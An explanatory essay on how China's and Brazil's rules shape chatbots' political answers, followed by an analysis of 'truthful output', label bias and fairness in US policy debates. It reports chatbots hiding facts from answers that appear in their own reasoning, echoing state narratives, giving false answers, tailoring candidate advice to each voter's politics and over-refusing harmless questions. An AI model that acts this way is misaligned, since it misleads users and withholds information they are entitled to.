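China and Brazil openly regulate what AI services may say about politics. Chinese rules prohibit, among much else, AI content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Brazil's electoral court prohibits AI services from telling people whom to vote for. China's government limits discussion of itself at all times, and public AI services must pass its checks before launch. Brazil's rule, by contrast, is for elections and treats the president and his rivals alike, and Brazilians are free to criticize it. Outsiders have tested chatbots under both sets of rules, so there is some evidence of how the rules affect the answers.

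### China's case for its limits

The Chinese government describes its rules as a way to let a useful technology grow without endangering the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Measures) have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Their stated aims include protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. In October 2023 China also proposed that other countries adopt principles opposing the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's affairs. On this view, a chatbot with millions of users resembles a broadcaster that could spread rumours or stir up unrest, and each country may decide for itself what its broadcasters must not say.

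Other governments share some of this worry. The United States has told its own AI testers to assess "malign foreign influence" from rival countries' systems, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from the US standards agency NIST. But the Measures cover true statements as well as false rumours, and an argument for stopping false rumours doesn't justify stopping true statements.

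Pan and Xu quote the main political clause, Article 4, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). The clause requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", a list of twelve official ideals that includes democracy, freedom, patriotism and the rule of law. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability".

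The same article requires providers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed because the technology hallucinates. The ban on political content remained absolute in the final version. When a true answer would harm the nation's image, the safe choice for a provider is therefore to give a vaguer answer or none at all.

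### Test questions and pass rates

"Core socialist values" is too vague a term to build a product around. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that set tests for complying with the Measures, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. The provider must test the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

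The provider also needs a set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on samples from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

China's limit on refusals applies to questions a model should answer, which must include some about the country's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A company therefore can't pass the assessment by refusing everything sensitive. It has to train a model that discusses Chinese politics in a way an assessor will accept. This gives the company a reason to have the model leave information out instead of refusing, and a researcher who counted only refusals would miss those omissions.

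The document also calls for providers to bring their output closer to scientific common sense and "mainstream" understanding, as a matter of accuracy. This is reasonable for chemistry, but the Chinese state has great influence over what counts as mainstream in politics. A model could therefore meet the standard on political topics while contradicting facts that anyone outside China can check.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the CAC before launch. Pan and Xu report that 238 services did so in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611, according to CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia. The CAC can fine companies or shut them down.

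The regulator also intervenes after launch. During a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had improved its software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. These are rare public examples of a government describing the changes that companies made to their training data and filters under its supervision.

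### Refusals, omissions and falsehoods

A political limit can lead a model to refuse a question, leave out the important part of the answer, or say something false. A refusal at least lets the user know that something is missing. Pan and Xu looked for evidence of all three effects by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, generally repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

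When the researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals. Short answers are only indirect evidence of omission, since a brief answer can be complete.

The results on false answers are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, but ChatGLM and BaiChuan, the model that refused most, did so about 8% of the time, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. The measure includes evasions and ordinary hallucinations, so not every inaccurate answer comes from censorship.

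A Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer cast doubt on whether the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng was an activist, because no official information in China described him as one. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one model's answer was that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law," with no mention of the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. The answer about Liu could be a hallucination by a model trained on very little text about him, but the one about censorship looks more like steering because it repeats the government's own description.

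Chinese models might differ from American ones for reasons other than the rules. Censorship has removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it may lack information about certain events. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English and Chinese. Every model refused more often in Chinese, as this explanation predicts, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The difference between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain most of it.

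The version of ChatGLM in the study was released before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the other Chinese models. This fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, and its developers may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu say that their study does not prove cause. The study is also fairly old, since they wrote the questions in June 2023 and most of the models date from that year.

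### Changing one word in the question

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, published in September 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues found a better way to isolate the political limit. They tested ten models and found that overall comparisons between Chinese and American models depended on which models they included. They therefore also compared each model with itself by repeating the same political request and changing only the place, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. A model that is merely cautious should treat all three alike.

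The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when a request was set in China. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed action was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left harsh criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. These refusals are hard to explain as ordinary safety training, because a rally in favour of the government is no more dangerous in China than in an invented country. The experiment can't show whether the pattern came from the law, the training data or a company's own guess about what officials wanted.

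Some of the refusals were cruder than the state's own censorship. The models refused some criticism of the government that involved no organising, although they could tell criticism from organising when the researchers tested them. Liu and colleagues suggest a commercial reason. A government may find some criticism useful because it exposes corrupt officials, but a company gains nothing by allowing it and could get into trouble.

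The researchers also found that how models limited their answers varied by language. Models deflected, for instance by avoiding the question, in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split among 14 models from the West, China and Russia that were asked about political figures in six languages. It calls refusals "hard" censorship and selective omission "soft" censorship, and found that a model rarely used both at once. Both kinds appeared across the models, including Western ones, but were mostly aimed at the developer's home audience.

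Omissions are easier to detect in models that write out their reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers. DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but its answers often omitted material that appeared in its reasoning, especially when the question mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language. When a model mentions an event in its reasoning but not in its answer, missing training data can't explain the omission. Answers normally leave out some of the reasoning, but DeepSeek's answers stayed closer to its reasoning on neutral subjects.

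### What the US government measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, counts how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model agrees with in its answers. According to NIST's summary, CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

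In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones to tell whether Chinese models became more censored during the autumn.

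CAISI is not a neutral source. When it released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and the test counts Chinese narratives but not American ones. The figures are still consistent with the academic studies on the main point, that the limits are much stronger in Chinese. In English the effect can look modest, with DeepSeek V3.1 only two or three percentage points above the American models.

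The 26% figure comes from a November 2025 model and may not describe current Chinese AI, since Chinese developers have released stronger models since then. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring but reported only its capabilities and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards but gives no score for political censorship.

### Limits in the model and limits in the service

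A company can put a political limit in the model's weights or in the software of the service that people use. A filter on a Chinese website affects only that website's users, but a limit in the weights affects anyone who downloads and runs the model, including someone running it privately in Canada, to whom the Measures don't apply.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so filters on DeepSeek's service can't have caused the results. In *R1dacted*, a 2025 study, Naseh and colleagues also examined censorship in the DeepSeek R1 model itself. They collected a large set of political questions that R1 would not answer but other models would, then varied the topic, wording and language to see what triggered the refusals. Because they selected questions that R1 refused, the set is good for studying how the censorship works but can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

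The hosted services add their own limits. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that some questions made Ernie Bot suggest a new topic and then erase the earlier conversation from the user's history. They also say a service may suspend accounts after repeated blocked questions. Under the 2024 technical document, providers should suspend users who enter prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. Studies that query only the model can't detect either practice, so they probably understate the limits users in China face.

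It is unclear how hard the limits in the weights are to remove. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. A second model, trained on the first one's output, responded that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official line.

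Both findings could be right. A developer can fairly easily train a model to stop refusing, because the refusals are visible. A slanted choice of facts is harder to remove, because someone first has to notice it on each subject. European companies that adopt a cheap Chinese model may therefore remove the obvious censorship but keep some of the slant.

Text influenced by the Chinese state can also reach Western models through their training data. Fortune (2026) reports research on this effect but says the research doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies' models. Users may get similar answers whether or not the influence is deliberate.

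### Brazil's ban on voting advice

Brazil's rule comes from the judges of the Superior Electoral Court, which organises the country's elections and settles disputes about them. According to Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, Brazil created this system in 1932, after widespread fraud, because people thought a legislature had too much interest in the results to run elections fairly. *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* (Michelotti and Dourado, 2026) points out that the court has become Brazil's main AI regulator by default because Congress has not passed a general AI law.

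On 2 March 2026, Brazil's electoral court approved its rules for the October election. Under Resolution 23.755/2026, AI providers may not rank or recommend candidates, or give opinions that favour or disfavour them, even if the user asks. The court aims to prevent algorithms from interfering in voters' free choice (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). The court's president, Cármen Lúcia, had warned in January that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the vote.

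The court's concern was reasonable. A few foreign companies supply the chatbots, and nobody outside those companies can see why a chatbot puts one candidate first. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told the news agency AFP that voters would probably see chatbots as neutral and read their answers less critically. About one in ten people in his study of the 2025 Dutch election were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates. Some experiments suggest that talking with chatbots can change political attitudes.

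The weak point is the phrase about users' requests. An adult who asks a friend or a newspaper columnist for advice still chooses freely, and it isn't obvious why asking a chatbot is different. Brazilian law has long barred radio and television stations from giving a candidate privileged treatment, so the court was extending a familiar idea. But the rule for chatbots is stricter than the rules for broadcasters, because in 2018 Brazil's Supreme Court struck down a ban on broadcasters airing opinions for or against candidates.

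Brazilian lawyers also disagree about whether the court had the power to make such a rule. Fernando Neisser, an election lawyer, told Courthouse News that the court's resolutions can fill in the details of a law but can't create a new penalty or offence, although Congress gave it wider authority over digital technology in 2009. Law professor Ana Paula de Barcellos called AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory" because no clear law covers it. The resolution does not define "chatbot", and its general definition of AI is broad enough to cover many other programs.

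### What chatbots told Brazilian voters

Weeks after the court adopted the rule, AFP asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok who the best candidates for 2026 would be. All three ranked candidates, as The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the technically best options were two conservatives, Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema. Freitas had already ruled out running for president. President Lula ranked between second and fifth, and his main rival in the polls, Flávio Bolsonaro, ranked last or did not appear.

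These answers would have given a voter who relied on them an inaccurate and biased picture of the race. The supposedly best option included a man who was not running, and some of the lists left out one of the two leading candidates. Calling the choice technical also made an opinion sound like an expert finding, which is close to the court's concern.

In the same month, the Brazilian project Observatório IA nas Eleições gave the same 14 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI. Most of the chatbots ranked candidates on subjects such as the economy, public security and education, according to Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores*. Meta AI sometimes avoided a direct ranking but changed the order of the names in later answers. Carla Rodrigues, who coordinates the project, said technical limits alone could not explain the failures and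 blamed the companies' priorities.

She is probably right that the companies could have done more. Refusing to name a best candidate is much simpler than correcting every falsehood about a person, and the companies could have quickly added a line to the system prompt as a first step. That would not have worked every time, but the chatbots failed on even the most direct form of the question. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT "not to favour candidates", and Google said Gemini's answers don't necessarily reflect the company's views.

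The campaign group Eko invented three Brazilian voters, one right-wing, one progressive and one with no stated views, and put 25 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI between 24 June and 1 July. The chatbots still recommended candidates, and some changed their answers to suit the voter's politics (Lopes, 2026, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*). A tester who used only one voter profile could miss this, because a chatbot that matches its advice to each voter has no single favourite.

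Eko also checked the answers against election law, court rulings, official information and news reports. Meta AI was partly or completely wrong 24% of the time, ChatGPT and Grok 12%, and Gemini 8%. The gap between Gemini and both ChatGPT and Grok is one question in 25, which is too small to show that Gemini was better. Some of the mistakes concerned deadlines and voters' rights. These are arguably more harmful than a bad recommendation, since someone who misses a deadline may not be able to vote.

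### Enforcing the rule

The resolution sets no specific penalty for a chatbot that gives voting advice. Diogo Rais, an election lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine but would have to choose the amount, and the company could challenge it. No fine against a chatbot provider under this rule appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The court's usual method of enforcement works better against social networks than against chatbots. Neisser said the electoral courts can get a post taken down in an hour or two, partly because they have had agreements with the major platforms since 2018. In March the courts had no such agreement with OpenAI, and he didn't expect one in time for the election. A post also has an address and an author, while a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen and the court may never learn about it.

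The disputes that did reach the court involved more familiar material. According to *Eleições 2026* (Grecchi, 2026), the court was due in August to consider a complaint from a group of parties led by Lula's Workers' Party about an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro in a video at a rival party's convention. That case concerned material a party published rather than a chatbot's output. *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026), published five days before the first round, described novel interpretations and practical difficulties in how courts were applying the AI rules.

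Brazilians voted on 4 October. The tests show that the major chatbots were breaking the rule in April and again around the end of June. They can't show whether the companies fixed the problem in the last weeks of the campaign or whether the advice changed anyone's vote. The best-supported conclusion is that publishing the rule was not enough to make the companies comply during at least its first four months.

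A rule for one country may also be difficult to carry out. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, argued that such a rule could require structural changes because companies would find it hard to maintain a separate model for an election. This is true of changes made through training, but a system prompt or filter for users in Brazil would be much easier and would not change answers in other countries.

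### American criticism and the US midterms

In August a White House official attacked one of the Brazilian court's rules as "censorship", according to Correio do Povo's *TSE proíbe algoritmo de recomendar políticos na eleição*. The rule covers recommendation algorithms on social networks, which the court approved in February 2024, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Atacada pelos EUA, regra do TSE evita privilégio de candidatos por algoritmos* (2026). Experts quoted in Jornal de Brasília's *TSE barra recomendação algorítmica de candidatos nas redes* (2026) replied that the rule protects equality between candidates. The censorship objection would also apply to the court's separate rule on chatbots.

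Under American law the official would have a good case, because the reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* would probably also rule out a ban on a chatbot's opinions about candidates. But the White House wants neutral models for federal agencies, so it can't consistently say that wanting a neutral chatbot is censorship in itself. It can still distinguish the two cases by saying that Washington was acting as a customer while Brazil's court was regulating everyone.

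The US had no national rule against voting advice from AI when it held its midterm elections on 3 November. The day before, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

American and Brazilian voters thus got similar responses from many of the same companies' chatbots, although only Brazil had banned the advice. Nobody seems to have run the same test in both countries, so the rule may have had some effect, but it did not stop the chatbots from ranking candidates when Brazilian testers asked.

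### What the rules cost someone who wants the facts

China's limits apply to checkable facts, such as who Liu Xiaobo was and whether the Great Firewall exists. A student who asks a Chinese chatbot about them may get a refusal, an evasion or a false answer. Pan and Xu argue that the loss is greatest for people who know little to begin with. Someone who has never heard of Liu learns nothing about him, or is wrongly told that he was a Japanese scientist.

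These limits also affect people with no interest in politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. People in China also can't easily turn to a foreign chatbot for a second opinion, because the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023.

Brazil's rule restricts much less than China's. It forbids judgements about candidates, but a company could obey it fully and still explain how to vote and what each candidate proposes. However, a ban on opinions that "disfavour" a candidate could also discourage true answers. If a voter asks whether a candidate has a criminal conviction, an accurate "yes" is unfavourable to the candidate. A court should treat that answer as information, not opinion, but a cautious company might refuse to give it to avoid the legal risk.

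Blocking the whole subject is the easiest way for a company to be safe. In 2024 Google had Gemini decline questions about elections around the world and refer people to Google Search. This avoids voting recommendations, but it also keeps Gemini from telling a first-time voter which documents to bring to the polls.

The rule also bans a service that many voters would find useful. In Germany, millions of people use the Wahl-O-Mat, a public website that asks for their views on a list of policies and shows which parties agree with them most. A Brazilian user on X tried something similar when he gave Grok six criteria and asked which candidate fitted them. If the chatbot used the candidates' published positions and showed how it reached its answer, the result could be more accurate than most political conversation, but the resolution would still ban it as a ranking.

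The rule against recommendations does little to help a Brazilian who only wants to know how and when to vote. Eko's testers found wrong deadlines and misstatements of voters' rights, errors a chatbot can make without favouring anybody. Companies could correct most of these errors without settling any political argument by having their chatbots consult the electoral court's published information.

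## Whether there is a truthful answer for an order to alter

An official source can settle a question about a voting deadline, but many of the outputs in the American dispute have no published answer to compare them with. In *Executive Order 14365* (2025), President Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", but he did not define a truthful output.

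"Truthful output" can be read narrowly or broadly. Read narrowly, it means a true statement that a state makes a developer replace with a false one. Hardly anybody would defend a law that required this, but an official trying to prove that such a law existed would first have to show that the original output was true. Read broadly, it means whatever the model produced before the developer adjusted it to obey the state. That is much easier to prove, but it assumes the model was right originally. Trump said Colorado's original AI law might force models to give false results, but he offered no evidence that the unadjusted results were true.

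### What makes an answer true

The statement that Phil Weiser is Colorado's attorney general is true in December 2026, whatever anyone thinks of him. It will become false when Jena Griswold succeeds him. A model that learned Weiser's name in training may keep naming him until the developer updates the model or has it search the web. When a fact changes like this, altering the output is sometimes the only way to keep it truthful.

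A hiring tool that gives applicants a 70% chance of doing the job well is accurate if about 70 in every 100 of them would do it well. But an employer can check this only for the people it hired. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that "success" in a job is itself ambiguous. One employer might measure it by sales and another by how long people stay, so two accurate tools could rank the same applicants in opposite orders.

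The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law goes further and argues that the FTC wrongly presumes these systems can predict behaviour accurately. This is too sweeping as a general rule, because a tool can be unreliable about individuals and still do better than guessing across thousands of loan applications. But the argument is a good reason not to call a single score the truth about a person.

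Suppose a user asks which of two tax policies is fairer. A model can estimate what each would cost a low-income family and report how many voters or economists prefer each. Neither answer settles whether fairness means equal shares, rewards for effort or help for the worst off. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true at all, but either way nobody has a method of checking the answer that both sides would accept. A government that orders a change to the model's answer therefore has no accurate answer to restore.

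Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF conclude that the concept of accuracy is clear in medical diagnosis, less clear for job applications and "incoherent" for a language model as a whole, which they compare to a search engine. The last claim goes a little too far, because testers can ask a chatbot 500 factual questions and count the right answers. But the score applies only to similar questions, and no list of questions could give a single figure that also covered whether taxes are fair.

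### Why an unadjusted model can be wrong

The same three groups explain that, in the strictest technical sense, a language model is accurate when it matches the probabilities of the language it learned from. If most web pages on the subject repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that repeated it too would be accurate in this sense but still wrong. Training the model to give the right answer would alter its output and make it truthful.

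Models that score people learn from past decisions and can copy the mistakes in them. Isley and colleagues cite an algorithm that used patients' future health spending as a stand-in for medical need. White patients spent more on average than equally sick Black patients, so the algorithm could predict spending well and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed. Whether its output was accurate therefore depends on whether the hospital wanted to estimate spending or medical need.

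### One thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 500 of them are qualified. Past managers rated only 400 of the 500 as qualified, but made no other mistakes. A model that copies their ratings perfectly is right about 900 people, namely the 400 qualified people it accepts and the 500 unqualified people it rejects.

A regulator now tells the company to find the missing 100. If the developer's adjustment adds exactly the right people, the model becomes right about all 1,000. If only *k* of the 100 added people are qualified, the model makes 800 + 2*k* correct decisions, so the adjustment improves accuracy only if *k* is more than 50. Choosing 100 people at random from the 600 rejected applicants would add about 17 who are qualified, making the model less accurate than it was before the order.

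Now suppose the managers were right and only 400 people are qualified. Copying their ratings would classify everyone correctly, while a rule requiring 500 selections would force the company to accept at least 100 unqualified people.

| Truly qualified | What the model does | People it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Copies the ratings | 900 |
| 500 | Adds the 100 overlooked people | 1,000 |
| 500 | Adds 100 rejected people at random | about 833 |
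| 400 | Copies the ratings | 1,000 |
| 400 | Selects 500 people | at most 900 |

The managers' records are identical in both cases, with 400 people marked qualified and 600 not, so nobody can tell from them alone whether the adjustment corrects an error or creates one. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as a skills test graded without names or the careers of rejected applicants at other companies.

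This is a serious problem for the FTC, which, according to Steptoe, treats changing outputs to avoid disparate impacts as a departure from accuracy. To prove that a company suppressed accuracy by accepting more applicants, the FTC would need to know how many were qualified. If the old ratings missed 100 qualified people, the model the agency objects to could be the accurate one.

The FTC's critics make the opposite mistake. NCLC and the Massachusetts Attorney General claim without qualification that correcting bias doesn't reduce accuracy. That is true if the records are wrong and the correction is applied to the right people, but false if the records are right.

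Testing a corrected model against the old ratings can also mislead a company. In the first case above, the perfect model would appear to make 100 mistakes and the flawed copy none. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes work by Wick and colleagues, who argued that the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes from this kind of test. When they tested against simulated fair labels, fairness and accuracy improved together, though simulating those labels required an assumption about how biased the real ones were.

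The same reasoning applies to pictures. The Lawyers' Committee cites a study in which an image generator showed some groups less often than their share of the workforce. If a third of a country's judges are women and a generator draws nearly all judges as men, raising the share of women to a third makes its pictures more representative. Raising it to half would overrepresent women, although no single picture of a judge would be false.

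### When a fairness rule makes a model more accurate

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, identify conditions under which a fairness rule helps even a company that cares only about accuracy. They imagine a group A whose labels are correct and a disadvantaged group B in which some qualified people are wrongly labeled "unqualified". A standard training method looks for the model that makes the fewest errors on these labels. If enough of B's qualified members are mislabeled, that model rejects everyone in B.

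Blum and Stangl then add a rule known as equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of the people labelled qualified in each group. The model can now reject all of B only if it also rejects every qualified person in A, and that would cause far too many errors. Training therefore returns to the model that is best on the true labels. When wrong labels are the only problem with the data, this works if

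(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*m*) − *e*] > 0

where *r* is B's share of the population, *e* is the error rate of the best possible model, and *m* is the share of B's qualified people with the wrong label. Suppose B is a quarter of the population, the best model is wrong 10% of the time, and 60% of B's qualified people carry the wrong label. The left side comes to 0.53, so the rule recovers the best model. Without the rule, only the part in square brackets matters for B. It comes to −0.28, and the model rejects the whole group.

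The proof assumes that the two groups really have equal shares of qualified people and that the wrong labels fall at random among B's qualified members. Blum and Stangl accept that equal shares may be unrealistic in some settings. In a real dispute, the two sides often disagree about whether the shares are equal. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to other kinds of data, provided that the most accurate model is fair and robust. Anyone applying the extended result still has to show that the most accurate model is fair.

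The choice of rule also matters. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of B's qualified members are missing from the data. Only a third of the people recorded in B are qualified, so the best model selects half of A and a third of B's records. That model would violate a rule requiring equal selection rates, so regulators who ask only for equal rates can't cite Blum and Stangl in support.

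### What happened with real applications

Isley and colleagues tested several remedies on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions staff had scored each application from 4 to 20. Isley and colleagues treated those scores as the truth, then made biased copies by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points. They trained models on the biased copies and used each model to select the top 20% of applicants.

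As the bias grew, the share of women admitted fell to almost nothing. The true scores of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men displaced stronger women. Copying the ratings was inaccurate, as in the first half of the applicant example. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports a similar effect. When qualified members of a disadvantaged group were wrongly marked as unqualified, models found a much smaller share of them.

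The researchers tried a common remedy, removing information about gender from the data, which pushes a model towards admitting men and women in proportion to their applications. The admitted class had lower true scores than under the best method they tried, probably because this remedy ignored real differences between the male and female applicants. Hiding names and pronouns didn't fully conceal gender, since a model could still often predict it from what remained.

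The best method used 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience. An AI model scored each application on these criteria, and the researchers trained the admissions model on the scores alone. Without a quota, the admissions model showed virtually no gender bias and admitted the strongest classes at every level of bias the researchers tested.

The bias in this experiment was artificial, and the "truth" was the staff's own opinion of the applicants. Isley and colleagues also note that there is no consensus on what admissions should reward, for example on how much leadership experience should count. Someone therefore has to judge what "qualified" means before anyone can count 400 or 500 qualified people.

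### Several models can be equally accurate

A developer can sometimes reduce unequal effects without losing accuracy. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that under American discrimination law, a rejected credit applicant can defeat a lender's defence by producing an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in selection rates between groups. Such models often exist because training involves chance. If a developer trains a model twice and changes only the order of the examples, the two versions may be equally accurate but wrong about different people.

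A company could keep retraining forever in the hope of finding a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding when to stop and tests it on credit and housing data. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap between groups by only hundredths of a percent on average. In several cases the gains became extremely small before the tenth model. This is a good answer to sceptics who fear an endless search, but a weaker one to those who doubt that the total reduction is worth having, because a search can stop improving while a large gap remains.

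These findings also weaken the idea that each applicant has one truthful output. If two models are equally accurate overall but only one accepts a particular borrower, neither decision can be singled out as the truthful one that a state would be altering. The FTC could still object if the developer hid its reason for choosing the fairer model, but it could not object that the choice reduced overall accuracy.

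### Whether training for truth makes a model lean left

The federal purchasing order requires chatbots to be both truthful and neutral, which assumes that a developer can achieve both at once. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model only for truth affects its political preferences. They studied reward models, which score possible answers during post-training so that the main model learns to give the higher-scoring ones.

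The researchers trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using every combination of four data sets and three base model sizes, 12 in all. The data sets covered questions designed to draw out false answers, facts from Wikipedia, science questions, and obvious facts written by other AI models. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

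The cause of the lean is still unknown. It remained after the researchers removed the political material they found in the training data, which made up about 2% of one data set and less than 1% of the others. They also considered style. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used the word "not" more often, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. To check, they trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. Its results suggested that style might explain the lean for the AI-written facts, but not for the other three data sets.

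Even if the truth leans left, the results by topic make this unlikely to explain the whole effect. By the study's estimates, the truth-trained models' left lean was more than three times as strong on labour unions as on climate change, where scientific evidence matters most. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. Training on science questions can't teach a model the correct view of the death penalty, so the models had probably picked up some other association, perhaps from pretraining. GPT-3.5, an older AI model, wrote the political statements and may have made one side's more plausible.

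An agency can't use the experiment to determine how a 2026 chatbot leans. The largest truth-trained model in it was tiny by current standards, and a chatbot goes through much more training than a reward model. A better test would be to train two copies of a current model, one with the truthfulness data and one without, and score their factual accuracy separately from their opinions. In a 2026 paper cited by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, David Rozado and Philip Tetlock propose a framework for separating a system's viewpoint preferences from its "epistemic integrity", which roughly means how well it handles evidence.

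### When balance is inaccurate

Accuracy and neutrality can conflict when one side of a political dispute denies a well-supported fact. Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism. A chatbot could spend three paragraphs on the studies that found no link and three on people who believe there is one. Every sentence might be true, but the parent would probably think that scientists are evenly divided. The World Health Organization committee's review of the research shows that they are not. This false balance misleads people by giving both views equal space.

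An accurate answer weighs each claim by the evidence for it. It can explain that many people distrust vaccines, and why, without presenting their distrust as evidence about autism. The federal truth-seeking principle seems to allow this, since it calls for models to acknowledge real uncertainty, not to invent it. Economists' studies reach different conclusions about how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so a chatbot that cited only the studies one party likes would also be inaccurate, because it would hide real uncertainty.

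The accurate answer on vaccines is neutral if neutrality means judging both sides' evidence by the same standard, but not if it means satisfying both sides equally, because one side will like the answer much better.

### Value judgements inside expert consensus

A developer can't avoid all of these problems by training a model to follow the experts, because experts' recommendations often combine facts with values. Economists who agree on how much damage climate change will do may still disagree about how high a carbon tax should be, partly because they discount future harm at different rates. Damage worth $100 billion a century from now counts as about $37 billion today at a discount rate of 1% a year, and as less than $1 billion at 5%. The choice of rate can depend on both market interest rates and moral views about what people owe to future generations.

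If most economists favoured a low discount rate, a chatbot could accurately say so, but it would go beyond the evidence by telling the user that a high carbon tax was therefore correct. Similarly, when doctors call a drug safe, they mean that its benefits outweigh its risks, and a patient who knows the same facts may reasonably weigh them differently.

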